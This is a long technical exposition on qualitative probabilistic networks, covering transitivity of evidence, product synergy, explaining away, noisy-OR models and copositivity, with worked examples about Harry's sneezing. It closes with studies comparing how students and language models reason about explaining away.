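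Shogenji expected the condition to hold for most testimony, because a witness's statement should no longer matter once we know whether it is true. But he noticed exceptions. Suppose the Dalai Lama says, in Hindi, that he lives in India. Living in India makes him more likely to speak Hindi, but his statement is evidence that he speaks Hindi even for someone who already knows where he lives.

Roche argued that exceptions of this kind are harmless, because support remains transitive as long as x does not lower the probability of z, whether y is true or false. The two extra terms in Shogenji's identity are then zero or positive, so they cannot reduce the positive term from the chain. In a signed network, this corresponds to a direct plus arrow from x to z alongside a plus chain through y. The Dalai Lama example meets Roche's condition, but the playing card example does not.

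Roche's condition also helps locate the problem in a harder example, which Roche adapts from the philosopher Fred Dretske. An animal at the zoo looks like a zebra. This supports its being a zebra, and a zebra can't be a mule painted with stripes. Yet the animal's appearance may also be evidence that it is a painted mule. Suppose 90 percent of the animals it might be are zebras, 1 percent are painted mules, and the rest look nothing like zebras. Seeing the stripes raises the probability of a painted mule from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. Roche's condition fails because, among animals that aren't zebras, all those that look like zebras are painted mules.

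Roche's condition is sufficient for transitivity, but not necessary. He imagines drawing one of 15 numbered billiard balls. A number from 1 to 7 supports the ball's being the 1 or the 3, which in turn supports its being odd. Transitivity holds here, because a number from 1 to 7 also supports the ball's being odd. But if the ball is neither the 1 nor the 3, a number from 1 to 7 makes an odd number less likely. This direct influence is negative, though too weak to reverse the overall result.

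Under Roche's condition, unlike Shogenji's, evidence can also grow stronger along the chain. Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate this with haemophilia among Queen Victoria's descendants. Her son Leopold had the disease, and his daughter Alice had a son, Rupert. Rupert's chance of haemophilia is one half if we know only that Alice was a carrier, but slightly higher if we know only that Leopold had the disease, because Alice might have inherited the gene from both parents. She would then have had haemophilia herself and would certainly have passed it on to a son.

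The problem comes from treating Alice's condition as yes-or-no. "Not a carrier" covers both a woman without the gene and a woman with two copies, and Leopold's condition helps distinguish the two. As Atkinson and Peijnenburg note, giving the variable three values (normal, carrier and haemophiliac) makes Leopold's and Rupert's conditions independent again once Alice's is known. Merging values to keep a variable two-valued can therefore break the independence that the chain rule depends on.

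### Why chaining requires dominance

For variables with more than two values, the chain rule also helps to settle what a plus has to mean. In 1987 Wellman reported that, under a few basic requirements, first-order stochastic dominance is necessary as well as sufficient for combining signs along chains. The 1988 thesis sets out the requirements:

- **Form.** A plus from A to B must compare the distribution of B at a higher value of A with its distribution at a lower value, and the same relation between the two must hold for every such pair of values and in every context.
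- **Two-valued case.** If B is true-or-false, the relation must reduce to the familiar one, in which the higher value of A makes B at least as probable.
- **Chaining.** Signs must multiply along a chain whose ends have no direct arrow between them.

The proof adds a true-or-false variable C to the end of the chain. The probability that C is true may rise with B in any way, so the arrow from B to C has a plus sign. If A positively influences B, chaining then requires that A positively influence C. Since C has only two values, this means that a higher value of A must not lower the probability that C is true.

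Now let C be an alarm that sounds exactly when B reaches some threshold. The probability of the alarm is the probability that B reaches the threshold, so a higher value of A must not lower that probability either. Since this must hold for every threshold, the requirement is the same as dominance.

The chain rule would fail if signs were defined by averages. In the previous section's example, one treatment produces a concentration of 1 or 100 with equal probability, and the other always produces 20. The first has the higher average, so with that treatment ranked higher, the arrow from treatment to concentration would get a plus. The arrow from concentration to an alarm that sounds at 15 or above also has a plus. By the chain rule, the alarm should be at least as likely to sound with the first treatment as with the second, but it sounds half the time with the first and always with the second.

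Wellman conceded that the first requirement weakens the result somewhat, because it excludes quadrant dependence from the start even though quadrant dependence would also allow chaining. His objection to quadrant dependence, that a decision-maker has to choose a single value, rests on a second theorem. Suppose a patient's welfare rises with B, and A affects welfare only through B. Then raising A is guaranteed not to reduce expected welfare, whatever the exact relation between B and welfare, if and only if A influences B in the sense of dominance. A patient who benefits only from a concentration of at least 15 should have the second treatment, and one who benefits only at 100 the first.

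## Convergent arrows and the influence between causes

A cold and an allergy each make sneezing more likely, so multiplying the signs along cold → sneezing ← allergy gives + ⊗ + = +, which is wrong. If nobody knows whether Harry is sneezing, having a cold doesn't change the probability that he has an allergy, so the correct sign is zero. Once he is known to be sneezing, a cold makes an allergy less likely, so the correct sign is minus.

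The chain rule fails here because the two causes are not independent given whether Harry sneezes. With Henrion and Druzdzel's numbers, a cold and an allergy each have a probability of 0.08. A cold raises the probability of sneezing by 0.84, and sneezing raises the probability of an allergy by 0.51, so the chain rule predicts that a cold raises the probability of an allergy by 0.43. In fact a cold does not change the probability of an allergy, so the two extra terms in Shogenji's identity, one for cases where Harry sneezes and one for cases where he doesn't, must add up to −0.43.

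The same argument applies to any two independent causes that both raise the probability of an effect, or both lower it. The extra terms must have a negative sum, so each cause must make the other less likely when the effect is present, when it is absent, or in both cases. If one cause raises the probability of the effect and the other lowers it, each must make the other more likely in at least one of the two cases. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) prove both results in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*. The signs on the arrows are not enough to determine in which case the influence occurs.

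### The intercausal theorem

Henrion and Druzdzel supplied the missing condition in 1990. Suppose A and B are independent causes of C, neither of them certain or impossible, and C turns out to be true. The influence between A and B then has the same sign as

P(c | a, b) × P(c | not-a, not-b) − P(c | a, not-b) × P(c | not-a, b).

If C has other parents, the sign must be the same for every combination of their values.

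The proof uses Bayes' rule. Because A and B are independent to begin with,

P(b | a, c) = P(c | a, b) × P(b) / P(c | a),

and the same holds with not-a in place of a. Subtracting the second version from the first, over a common denominator, leaves the numerator

P(b) × [P(c | a, b) × P(c | not-a) − P(c | not-a, b) × P(c | a)].

Here P(c | a) is the average of P(c | a, b) and P(c | a, not-b), weighted by P(b) and P(not-b), and P(c | not-a) is a similar average. When one substitutes these averages, the terms weighted by P(b) cancel, which gives

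P(b | a, c) − P(b | not-a, c) = P(b) × P(not-b) × [P(c | a, b) × P(c | not-a, not-b) − P(c | a, not-b) × P(c | not-a, b)] / [P(c | a) × P(c | not-a)].

The difference in the numerator's square brackets determines the sign, because everything else in the formula is positive. For Harry's sneezing, this difference is 0.99 × 0 − 0.90 × 0.90 = −0.81. The whole formula gives −0.91, which is the drop in the probability of an allergy from 1 without a cold to 0.09 with one.

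Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, called this property product synergy and added it to qualitative probabilistic networks. Each value of the effect C has its own product synergy, so a true-or-false effect has two. They also used the result to justify Occam's razor. When one confirmed cause reduces the need for others, a diagnostic program can drop many combinations of diseases from its search.

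In terms of ratios, product synergy is positive if A multiplies the probability of C by a larger factor when B is present than when B is absent. The turning point in Wellman's example of arrow reversal is 0.45 because the two factors are equal there (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.45). *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) expresses the same idea in logarithms. If the logarithm of C's probability is the sum of a term for A, a term for B and an interaction term, then observing C changes the log odds ratio between A and B by exactly the interaction term.

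### Noisy-OR and explaining away

Explaining away occurs when the influence between two causes of an observed effect is negative. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of party guests who develop a fever, either from tainted sandwiches or from flu they caught earlier. A feverish guest who ate no sandwiches must have had flu, so among guests with a fever, eating the sandwiches is evidence against flu.

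The best-known model with this property is noisy-OR. Each cause that is present either produces the effect or fails to, independently of the others, and the effect is absent only if every cause fails. The probability that a cause succeeds is its strength. A leak probability covers causes that the model does not mention. For two causes with strengths p and q and a leak of l, the probability that the effect is absent is

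- 1 − l with neither cause,
- (1 − l)(1 − p) with the first cause alone,
- (1 − l)(1 − q) with the second cause alone, and
- (1 − l)(1 − p)(1 − q) with both.

Harry's paw marks follow the noisy-OR model, with a strength of 0.5 for both cat and dog and a leak of 0.1. The probability of paw marks is 0.775 with both animals, 0.55 with one and 0.10 with neither. The product difference is 0.775 × 0.10 − 0.55 × 0.55 = −0.225. For any strengths p and q and leak l, it is −(1 − l)pq, so noisy-OR causes always explain each other away when the effect is present.

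When the effect is absent, the causes remain independent. The product of the first and last entries in the list equals the product of the middle two, so the product difference is zero. Agosta (1991), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" Node Distributions*, illustrates this with two possible pets, a blue Persian and a short-haired red tabby. If a visitor finds paw prints, learning about the Persian makes the tabby less likely. If the visitor searches the house and finds none, both cats become less likely, but learning about one no longer affects belief in the other.

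A noisy-OR model of an effect with ten causes needs ten strengths and a leak instead of 1,024 probabilities. Van Gerven, Lucas and van der Weide (2008), in *A generic qualitative characterization of independence of causal influence*, cite the use of noisy-OR in QMR-DT, a medical system that covers about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. The builder of such a system does not have to ask an expert about each pair of diseases, because the model already fixes the sign of the influence between them.

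A leak can greatly weaken explaining away. If something else made Harry sneeze 30 percent of the time, a sneeze without a cold would raise the probability of an allergy only to 0.21, and a sneeze with a cold would leave it at 0.08. The difference would be 0.13 instead of 0.91.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 language models with 48 students who answered the same questions about two causes of one effect. Learning that one cause was present lowered the probability the students gave the other by only about 0.1, while most of the models showed a much larger drop. Dettki and colleagues count weak explaining away as a human bias, but a small drop may be reasonable because the questions gave no probabilities and the students seem to have allowed for unmentioned causes. The students also let one cause affect their belief in the other when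 they knew nothing about the effect, which is harder to defend because the instructions described the causes as independent.

### Causes that support each other

Two causes can also make each other more likely once their common effect is observed. In Henrion and Druzdzel's example, flammable material and an ignition source together cause combustion, which may produce smoke, though smoke can also have other origins. Suppose the probability of smoke is 0.90 if both are present and 0.05 otherwise. The product difference is 0.90 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0425, which is positive. If the prior probability of an ignition source is 0.10, seeing smoke leaves it at 0.10 when flammable material is absent but raises it to 0.67 when flammable material is present. The probability rises because flammable material makes fire a better explanation of the smoke, and fire requires an ignition source.

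All the arrows in this example have plus signs, as in the sneezing example, so the network builder has to supply the sign between the causes separately.

A product synergy can be definite even when the signs of the arrows are not. Van Gerven and colleagues describe a serious illness with two drugs, either of which can save the patient, but which are fatal if both take effect. The illness causes body failure in 90 percent of patients, and the drugs take effect in 30 and 60 percent. An ill patient's chance of survival is then:

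| | Second drug | No second drug |
|---|---|---|
| **First drug** | 0.568 | 0.37 |
| **No first drug** | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The first drug helps a patient who is not taking the second and harms one who is, so its arrow to survival is marked with a question mark. The product synergy still has a definite sign for each outcome. It is negative for survival, since 0.568 × 0.10 is less than 0.37 × 0.64, and positive for death, since 0.432 × 0.90 is greater than 0.63 × 0.36. So if an ill patient has died, evidence that the patient took one drug makes it more likely that they also took the other.

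### Product synergy and additive synergy

Wellman's thesis had already defined a kind of synergy, which compares sums instead of products. Two causes have positive additive synergy if

P(c | a, b) + P(c | not-a, not-b) ≥ P(c | a, not-b) + P(c | not-a, b).

Positive additive synergy means that two causes together raise the probability of their common effect C by at least the sum of their separate effects. Additive synergy is useful for prediction and planning, such as deciding whether one treatment works better alongside another. For diagnosis, where the effect is known and the causes are uncertain, product synergy is useful.

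Additive synergy and product synergy can differ in sign. Suppose each of two causes doubles the probability of an effect, from 0.1 with neither cause to 0.2 with either one and 0.4 with both. The additive synergy is positive, because the joint increase of 0.3 exceeds the sum of the separate increases, 0.1 + 0.1. The product synergy is zero, because 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.2, so observing the effect leaves the causes independent.

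Write r for the probability of C with both causes, s and t for its probability with A alone and B alone, and u for its probability with neither. Expanding the brackets gives

(1 − r)(1 − u) − (1 − s)(1 − t) = (ru − st) − (r + u − s − t).

The product difference for C false therefore equals the product difference for C true minus the additive difference. In a noisy-OR, the product difference for C false is zero, so the other two differences are equal.

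Agosta also shows that two causes cannot stay independent for both values of C if both affect C. That would require ru = st and r + u = s + t. Two pairs of numbers with the same sum and product are the same pair, so r and u would equal s and t in some order, and either A or B would make no difference to C.

In their 1990 paper, Henrion and Druzdzel stated that positive product synergy implies positive additive synergy if "either or both" of the causes have a positive influence. One positive influence is not enough, as this table shows:

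| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| **A true** | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| **A false** | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A raises the probability of C in both columns, and B lowers it in both rows. The product synergy is positive because 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.325 is greater than 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.320. But the additive synergy is negative because 0.65 + 0.50 = 1.15 is less than 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20.

The implication does hold if both influences are positive. In that case r is the largest of the four probabilities, so (r − s)(r − t) ≥ 0. Multiplying out and dividing by r gives r + st/r ≥ s + t. Positive product synergy means u ≥ st/r, so r + u ≥ s + t. If both influences are negative, u is the largest probability and the same argument works with r and u exchanged.

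Renooij proved this corrected version in 1996, along with its counterpart for causes with opposite signs, where positive additive synergy implies positive product synergy. She also states in her thesis that when the influences have the same sign, zero product synergy implies zero additive synergy and vice versa. The example of two causes that each double the probability refutes the first implication. The converse fails for causes whose effects add, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Their additive synergy is zero, but they explain each other away because 0.3 × 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 0.2.

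### An unobserved third cause

The definition of product synergy covers every value of C's other parents, which might seem to make it safe when one of those parents is unobserved. Druzdzel and Henrion discovered in 1993 that it isn't. In their example, C has three independent causes, A, B and X, and these probabilities:

| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X true** | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
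| **X false** | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| **X unknown, P(X) = 0.5** | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The product synergy of A and B is negative both when X is true, because 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594 is less than 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.640, and when X is false, because 0 is less than 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. In the last row, which averages the first two, it is positive, because 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.297 exceeds 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.250.

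Suppose B also has a probability of 0.5 beforehand, and C turns out to be true. The probability of B is then:

| | A true | A false |
|---|---|---|
| **X true** | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| **X false** | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| **X unknown** | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Learning that A is true makes B less likely if the value of X is known, but more likely if it is not, because A also explains away X. In this example, learning that A is true instead of false lowers the probability of X from 0.88 to 0.60, and B is a more likely explanation when X is absent. This positive indirect effect of A on B outweighs the negative direct effect here.

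The signs on arrows and additive synergy still hold after averaging over an unobserved parent, as long as the weights in the average do not depend on A. Observing C, however, makes those weights depend on A.

Druzdzel and Henrion point out that the product difference is a quadratic function of the probability of X, so it can be negative at both ends and positive in between. If w is the probability of X, the difference in their example is

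−0.046w² + 0.274w(1 − w) − 0.04(1 − w)².

It is positive when w lies between about 0.13 and 0.85.

Their repaired definition, product synergy II, takes the middle term into account. If X has n values, one forms an n × n matrix **D** whose entry in row i and column j is

P(c | a, b, xᵢ) × P(c | not-a, not-b, xⱼ) − P(c | not-a, b, xᵢ) × P(c | a, not-b, xⱼ).

Multiplying each entry by P(xᵢ) × P(xⱼ) and adding the results gives the product difference with X averaged out. In matrix notation this sum is **p**ᵀ**Dp**, where **p** lists the probabilities of X's values. The old definition uses only the diagonal entries, where both factors have the same value of X. Under the new definition, the synergy is negative if **p**ᵀ**Dp** ≤ 0 for every **p** without negative entries, and positive if **p**ᵀ**Dp** ≥ 0 for every such **p**. Druzdzel and Henrion proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient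 for the influence between A and B to keep its sign whatever the distribution of X.

Noisy-OR does not have this problem. If X is a third noisy-OR cause with strength m, averaging over it multiplies every probability of the effect's absence by the same factor, 1 − mP(X). The result is another noisy-OR with a larger leak, so A and B still explain each other away.

The new definition is harder to apply to other interactions. An expert may be able to say that two diseases compete to explain a symptom, but hardly anyone could judge a matrix of differences between products without numbers, which qualitative networks are meant to avoid.

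### Testing the matrix condition

Druzdzel and Henrion called a matrix **M** "half positive semi-definite" if **x**ᵀ**Mx** ≥ 0 for every vector **x** without negative entries. Mathematicians call such a matrix copositive. Ordinary positive semi-definiteness requires the inequality for all vectors and is easy to test. A matrix is copositive if it is the sum of a positive semi-definite matrix and a matrix without negative entries. Druzdzel and Henrion conjectured the converse, that every copositive matrix is such a sum, and reported proofs for the 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 cases.

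Mathematicians had settled the question three decades earlier. According to *Sum-of-squares certificates for copositivity via test states* (2023), Diananda proved in 1962 that the decomposition always exists for matrices up to 4 × 4, and Hall and Newman showed a year later that it can fail at 5 × 5. Their counterexample was the Horn matrix, which *Demystifying the characterization of SDP matrices in mathematical programming* (2022) writes out in full. If the numbers 1 to 5 stand in a ring, the entry for two neighbours is −1 and every other entry is 1. The sum **x**ᵀ**Hx** can be written in two ways:

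- (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₅)² + 4x₂x₄ + 4x₃(x₅ − x₄)
- (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + x₅)² + 4x₂x₅ + 4x₁(x₄ − x₅)

For a vector without negative entries, the first expression is nonnegative if x₅ ≥ x₄, and the second is nonnegative if x₄ ≥ x₅. The matrix is therefore copositive, but Hall and Newman showed that it has no decomposition of the required kind.

Deciding whether a general matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, as *On the Exactness of Sum-of-Squares Approximations* (2022) notes, so a fast method that works in all cases is unlikely to exist. *Disjunctive Sum of Squares* (2026) proposes a series of increasingly powerful partial tests, built from optimisation problems whose matrices stay the same size as the original.

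The matrices in product synergy II are easier to test than general ones because **p**ᵀ**Dp** depends on **p** only through the four averaged probabilities of C. By Carathéodory's theorem, any four totals obtained by weighting many values of X can also be obtained by weighting at most four of them. The new weights may not add up to 1, but rescaling them does not change the sign of **p**ᵀ**Dp**. One therefore needs to check only groups of four values of X, and the conjecture is true for 4 × 4 matrices, so its failure for 5 × 5 matrices does not affect this test.

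The number of groups can still be very large. Druzdzel and Henrion treat several unobserved causes as a single variable with a value for each combination, so ten true-or-false causes give 1,024 combinations and more than 45 billion groups of four.

### Indirect evidence

The host's offer of a handkerchief is indirect evidence that Harry sneezed, so it also makes a cold and an allergy relevant to each other. Let D be a piece of evidence that depends on A and B only through C. Its strength is the likelihood ratio

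λ = P(d | c) / P(d | not-c).

Evidence supports C when λ is above 1, counts against it when λ is below 1, and is irrelevant when λ equals 1. A λ of zero would rule C out, and as λ grows without limit the evidence approaches a direct observation of C.

One can find the sign between A and B by applying the intercausal theorem to D instead of C. Averaging over C gives

P(d | a, b) = P(d | not-c) × [1 + (λ − 1) × P(c | a, b)],

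and similar expressions for the other three combinations. Substituting them into the product difference and dropping a positive factor leaves

(λ − 1) × [(r + u − s − t) + (λ − 1)(ru − st)].

The first term in the square brackets is the additive difference, and the second contains the product difference for C true. When the evidence is weak, λ is close to 1 and the second term is small, so additive synergy determines the sign. When λ is very large, the second term outweighs the first, so product synergy determines the sign.

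For noisy-OR the two differences are equal and negative, so the expression reduces to λ(λ − 1)(ru − st). It is negative for any evidence in favour of the effect (λ > 1) and positive for any inconclusive evidence against it (0 < λ < 1). Suppose the host would offer a handkerchief with probability 0.50 if Harry sneezed and 0.05 otherwise, so λ = 10. After the offer, the probability of an allergy is 0.44 if he has no cold and 0.09 if he has one.

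Suppose instead that a guest in the next room reports hearing no sneeze. The guest misses 20 percent of sneezes and never imagines one, so λ = 0.2. The probability of an allergy is then 0.02 if Harry has no cold and 0.06 if he has one. The report is much weaker evidence against an allergy if Harry has a cold, because he probably did sneeze and the guest missed it. If Harry were certain that he had not sneezed, λ would be zero, and the cold and the allergy would be independent again.

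The same formula gives the signs for other kinds of interaction. The second column lists the probabilities of C with both causes, with A alone, with B alone and with neither.

| Interaction | Probabilities of C | C true | C false | Inconclusive evidence for C | Inconclusive evidence against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-OR | 0.99, 0.90, 0.90, 0 | − | 0 | − | + |
| Effects add | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | − | − | − | − |
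| Effects multiply | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | − | + | − |
| Both causes needed | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | − | + | − |

The last row describes combustion in the smoke example. Someone who observes combustion already knows that both fuel and an ignition source are present, so finding one does not make the other more likely. It does so only when the evidence of combustion is indirect, such as smoke.

Druzdzel and Henrion turned these relationships into rules that use only signs. If the evidence supports C, and the additive synergy and the product synergy for C true have the same sign, then the influence between the causes has that sign. If the evidence counts against C, and the additive synergy and the product synergy for C false have opposite signs, then the influence has the sign of the product synergy. The rules apply only when C has two values, and they still hold with an unobserved third cause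 if the product synergies meet the repaired definition.

In other cases the sign of the influence between the causes can depend on how strong the evidence is. Suppose the probability of C is 0.1 with neither cause, 0.3 with either one and 0.6 with both. The additive difference is 0.1 and the product difference is −0.03, so the sign changes when λ − 1 = 0.1/0.03, or at λ of about 4.3. If the evidence is twice as likely with C as without it, learning that one cause is present raises the probability of the other, but if the evidence is ten times as likely, it lowers that probability. A network that records only signs has to mark the influence with a question mark in both cases.

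## Networks with one path between any two variables

In a singly connected network of two-valued variables, the rules for chains, reversed arrows and observed effects are enough to find the sign between any two variables. Henrion and Druzdzel designed their 1990 scheme for this case.

### Finding and multiplying the signs

Suppose Harry learns the value of one variable and wants to know how this affects his belief in another. He finds the path between them and checks whether anything blocks it. If so, the sign is zero. If not, he follows the path and notes a sign for each step:

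- A predictive step, from cause to effect, has the sign of the arrow.
- A diagnostic step, from effect to cause, also has the sign of the arrow.
- An intercausal step goes from one cause of an observed effect directly to the other. Its sign is that of the product synergy for the observed value, and it replaces the signs of both arrows.

The product of these signs is the answer. If Harry has only indirect evidence of a common effect, such as the offer of a handkerchief, he uses the rules for indirect evidence to find the sign of the intercausal step.

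Earlier observations can change the strength of a step but not its sign. For example, sneezing multiplies the odds of an allergy by the same factor whether or not there is a cat, so a cat still makes an allergy more likely after sneezing is observed. The intercausal theorem also requires the two causes to be independent before anyone observes their effect. A singly connected network meets this requirement, because any other connection between the causes would be a second path. An unobserved third cause can still reverse the sign, so the builder has to use the repaired definition of product synergy.

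A single path cannot give conflicting signs, because Harry multiplies the signs along it. A product of pluses and minuses is always a plus or a minus, so the result can be a question mark only if one of the steps already had one. Conflicts can arise only when there is a second path, as in the digitalis network. Harry's network would have a conflict if dogs could also trigger his allergy. With paw marks observed, a dog would make an allergy less likely by making a cat less likely, but more likely through the new arrow from dog to allergy.

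### The dog barks

Harry is sneezing and has seen paw marks when he hears a dog bark. The path from barking to cold has six arrows, all with plus signs. Two pairs of arrows meet at observed effects, and both effects follow the noisy-OR model, so each pair becomes a single minus. That leaves four steps:

1. Barking is evidence of a dog (+).
2. A dog helps to explain the paw marks, so a cat becomes less likely (−).
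3. Without a cat, an allergy is less likely (+, since both fall together).
4. With an allergy less likely, a cold becomes a better explanation of the sneezing (−).

The product is + ⊗ − ⊗ + ⊗ − = +, so barking makes a cold more likely. Multiplying the signs of the six arrows would also give a plus, but only because the two errors cancel. For the shorter path from paw marks to cold, this method would give a plus when the correct sign is a minus.

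Henrion and Druzdzel's numbers confirm these signs. The paw marks and the barking affect the cold only through the cat, so it is easiest to calculate the probability of a cat first. Harry sneezes with probability 0.08 × 0.99 + 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.907 if he has an allergy and 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.072 if he doesn't. A cat causes an allergy with probability 0.8, so

P(sneezing | cat) = 0.8 × 0.907 + 0.2 × 0.072 = 0.740,

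and P(sneezing | no cat) = 0.072. The prior probability of a cat is 0.1. After the sneeze it is

0.1 × 0.740 / (0.1 × 0.740 + 0.9 × 0.072) = 0.0740 / (0.0740 + 0.0648) = 0.533.

Paw marks have a probability of 0.5725 with a cat and 0.145 without one, averaged over whether there is a dog. Seeing them raises the probability of a cat to

0.0740 × 0.5725 / (0.0740 × 0.5725 + 0.0648 × 0.145) = 0.819.

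Only a dog can bark in this model, so the barking makes the dog certain. The probabilities of paw marks are then 0.775 with a cat and 0.55 without one, and the probability of a cat falls to

0.0740 × 0.775 / (0.0740 × 0.775 + 0.0648 × 0.55) = 0.617.

The last step is from cat to cold. If Harry is sneezing and there is no cat, he must have a cold. If there is a cat, the probability of a cold is 0.08 × (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90) / 0.740 = 0.105. Once he is sneezing, the probability of a cold is therefore 1 − 0.895 × P(cat). A similar calculation gives 0.98 × P(cat) for an allergy.

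| Evidence so far | Dog | Cat | Allergy | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Sneezing | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Sneezing, paw marks | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Sneezing, paw marks, barking | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The chain rule gives the same result. The table below shows how much each variable changes the probability of the next, given the sneezing and the paw marks.

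| Step | Sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Barking to dog | + | 0.90 |
| Dog to cat | − | −0.25 |
| Cat to allergy | + | 0.98 |
| Allergy to cold | − | −0.91 |

The product of the differences is 0.20. The probability of a cold is 0.45 if Harry hears barking and 0.25 if he listens and hears none. The 0.27 in the earlier table is the average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely he is to hear barking.

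### What the signs determine

In this example, signs alone can put all four probabilities of a cold in order. Barking raises the probability, so 0.27 is below 0.45. To compare 0.45 with 0.52, we can suppose that Harry hears the barking before he sees the paw marks. The barking then has no effect on the probability of a cold, because the unobserved paw marks block the path. Seeing the paw marks lowers the probability, so 0.45 can't be higher than 0.52, the probability after sneezing alone. Similarly, if the sneeze comes last, the paw marks and barking don't affect the probability of a cold until he sneezes, which raises it from 0.08 to 0.45. The same argument without the barking shows that 0.27 is above 0.08.

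The signs leave out the size of each change. If a dog's strength as a cause of paw marks were 0.05 instead of 0.5, every sign would stay the same, but the barking would raise the probability of a cold only from 0.23 to 0.27. Harry also can't work out from the signs that an allergy is still more likely than a cold after the barking, or whether either is likely enough to justify taking medicine.

### How people solved the puzzle

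In the think-aloud study that inspired the scheme, subjects learned that Harry had started to sneeze and that the cause could be a cold or an allergy to cats, both of which had seemed about equally unlikely beforehand. They first judged how probable a cold was. They then judged how that probability should change given small paw prints on the furniture, and how it should change again given the bark of a small dog next door.

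Most subjects at first judged a cold about as likely as not, then less likely after the paw prints and more likely again after the barking. The network's figures of 0.52, 0.27 and 0.45 match these judgments, although the subjects received no numbers.

The subjects sometimes reached these answers by tracing clues from one event to the next, as the scheme does, but more often they compared complete scenarios. In one scenario, Harry has a cold, there is no cat, and a dog explains both the barking and the paw prints. In another, a cat has given him an allergy and he has no cold. Comparing every possible scenario would give the exact probability. Comparing only the few most likely ones is often a good approximation, but it can be very inaccurate if someone overlooks a likely scenario.

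The study is weak evidence about how people reason in general. Henrion and Druzdzel called their work exploratory, and did not report how many subjects they had or how many used each strategy. Their sample puzzle also has a small network with a single path between any two events, which makes it easy to trace a clue's effect step by step.

Vadhri Srinivas, B. Shekar and Rao (1996) later gave the same problems, one of them adapted to business strategy, mainly to graduate students in Bangalore. The one transcript they published shows a student tracing the effects of clues along causal chains and using explaining away. The student also considered whether two causes might have to act together, and whether an unmentioned cause might have produced the effect. The signs on the arrows do not represent either possibility. The first could change the product synergy from negative to positive, and the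 second corresponds to a leak.

### An explanation program

Henrion and Druzdzel also wrote a prototype program, QIQ ("Qualitative Interface to the Quantitative"), which explains the results of a numerical belief network in words. It describes each arrow with a phrase and a number, such as "Cat commonly (p=0.8) causes allergy". Because people interpret such phrases differently, users can choose among several scales or supply their own.

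To explain the probability of a cold, QIQ lists the main scenarios with and without one and groups the less likely ones together. After the sneeze, it gives a probability of 0.47 to a cold with no cat and 0.48 to an allergic reaction to a cat with no cold. These are almost equal because each scenario includes one unlikely event, either the cold or the cat.

After the paw marks and the barking are observed, the scenario with only a cold has probability 0.38 and the one with only an allergy has probability 0.56. QIQ prints 0.44 as the total probability of a cold, slightly below the exact 0.448, and describes a cold as "fairly unlikely". Its comparison of the two scenarios again mentions only the prior probabilities of a cold and a cat, which have not changed. The allergy scenario is now ahead because paw marks are more likely with a cat and a dog (0.775) than with a dog alone (0.55), but the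 explanation omits this. The trace of signs from barking to cold does include this effect, but not its size.

*Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* (Šutovský, 2013) describes a preliminary test of both kinds of explanation. People who practised with scenario explanations understood the system's reasoning better than people who practised without any. There was no significant difference between scenario explanations and those that traced evidence through the network.

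### Explaining away in people and language models

The students whom Dettki and colleagues compared with language models were New York University undergraduates. Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann collected their answers for a 2017 paper, and two studies from 2025 used the same answers. The students read, for example, that high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. They then answered 11 questions about the probability of one variable given some of the others, using a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers measure explaining away as

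P(first cause | effect, second cause absent) − P(first cause | effect, second cause present).

A positive result means that the answers moved in the right direction.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, asked four language models the same questions. GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro got the direction wrong, judging one cause more likely when the other was present.

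Newer models did better in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025). Of the 30 models and model settings tested, 27 explained away, and 24 did so more strongly than the students. Asking models to reason step by step helped some that had failed, including Claude 3 Haiku, but slightly weakened the effect in some that already showed it strongly, such as GPT-4o.

In their 2026 study, Dettki and colleagues tested whether the models' answers depended on familiar subject matter or were affected by irrelevant text. They replaced the variable names with random strings in some prompts, added irrelevant text to some, and asked for answers both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made eight versions of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost identically in all eight. In many other models, irrelevant text weakened explaining away, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.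 The students had answered only the original version, so the study can't show whether irrelevant text would affect people as much.

These experiments can test the direction of explaining away but not its size, which depends on the probabilities a person assumes. If each cause has a prior probability of 0.5 and the effect follows a noisy-OR model, the measure should be 0.43 with strengths of 0.9 and a leak of 0.05. With strengths of 0.5 and a leak of 0.4, it should be 0.09, which was the students' average. When Dettki fitted noisy-OR models to the answers, strong explaining away was associated with leaks of at most 0.1 and strengths of at least 0.75, provided the respondent also treated the causes as independent. Weak explaining away tended to occur with higher leaks and weaker causes.

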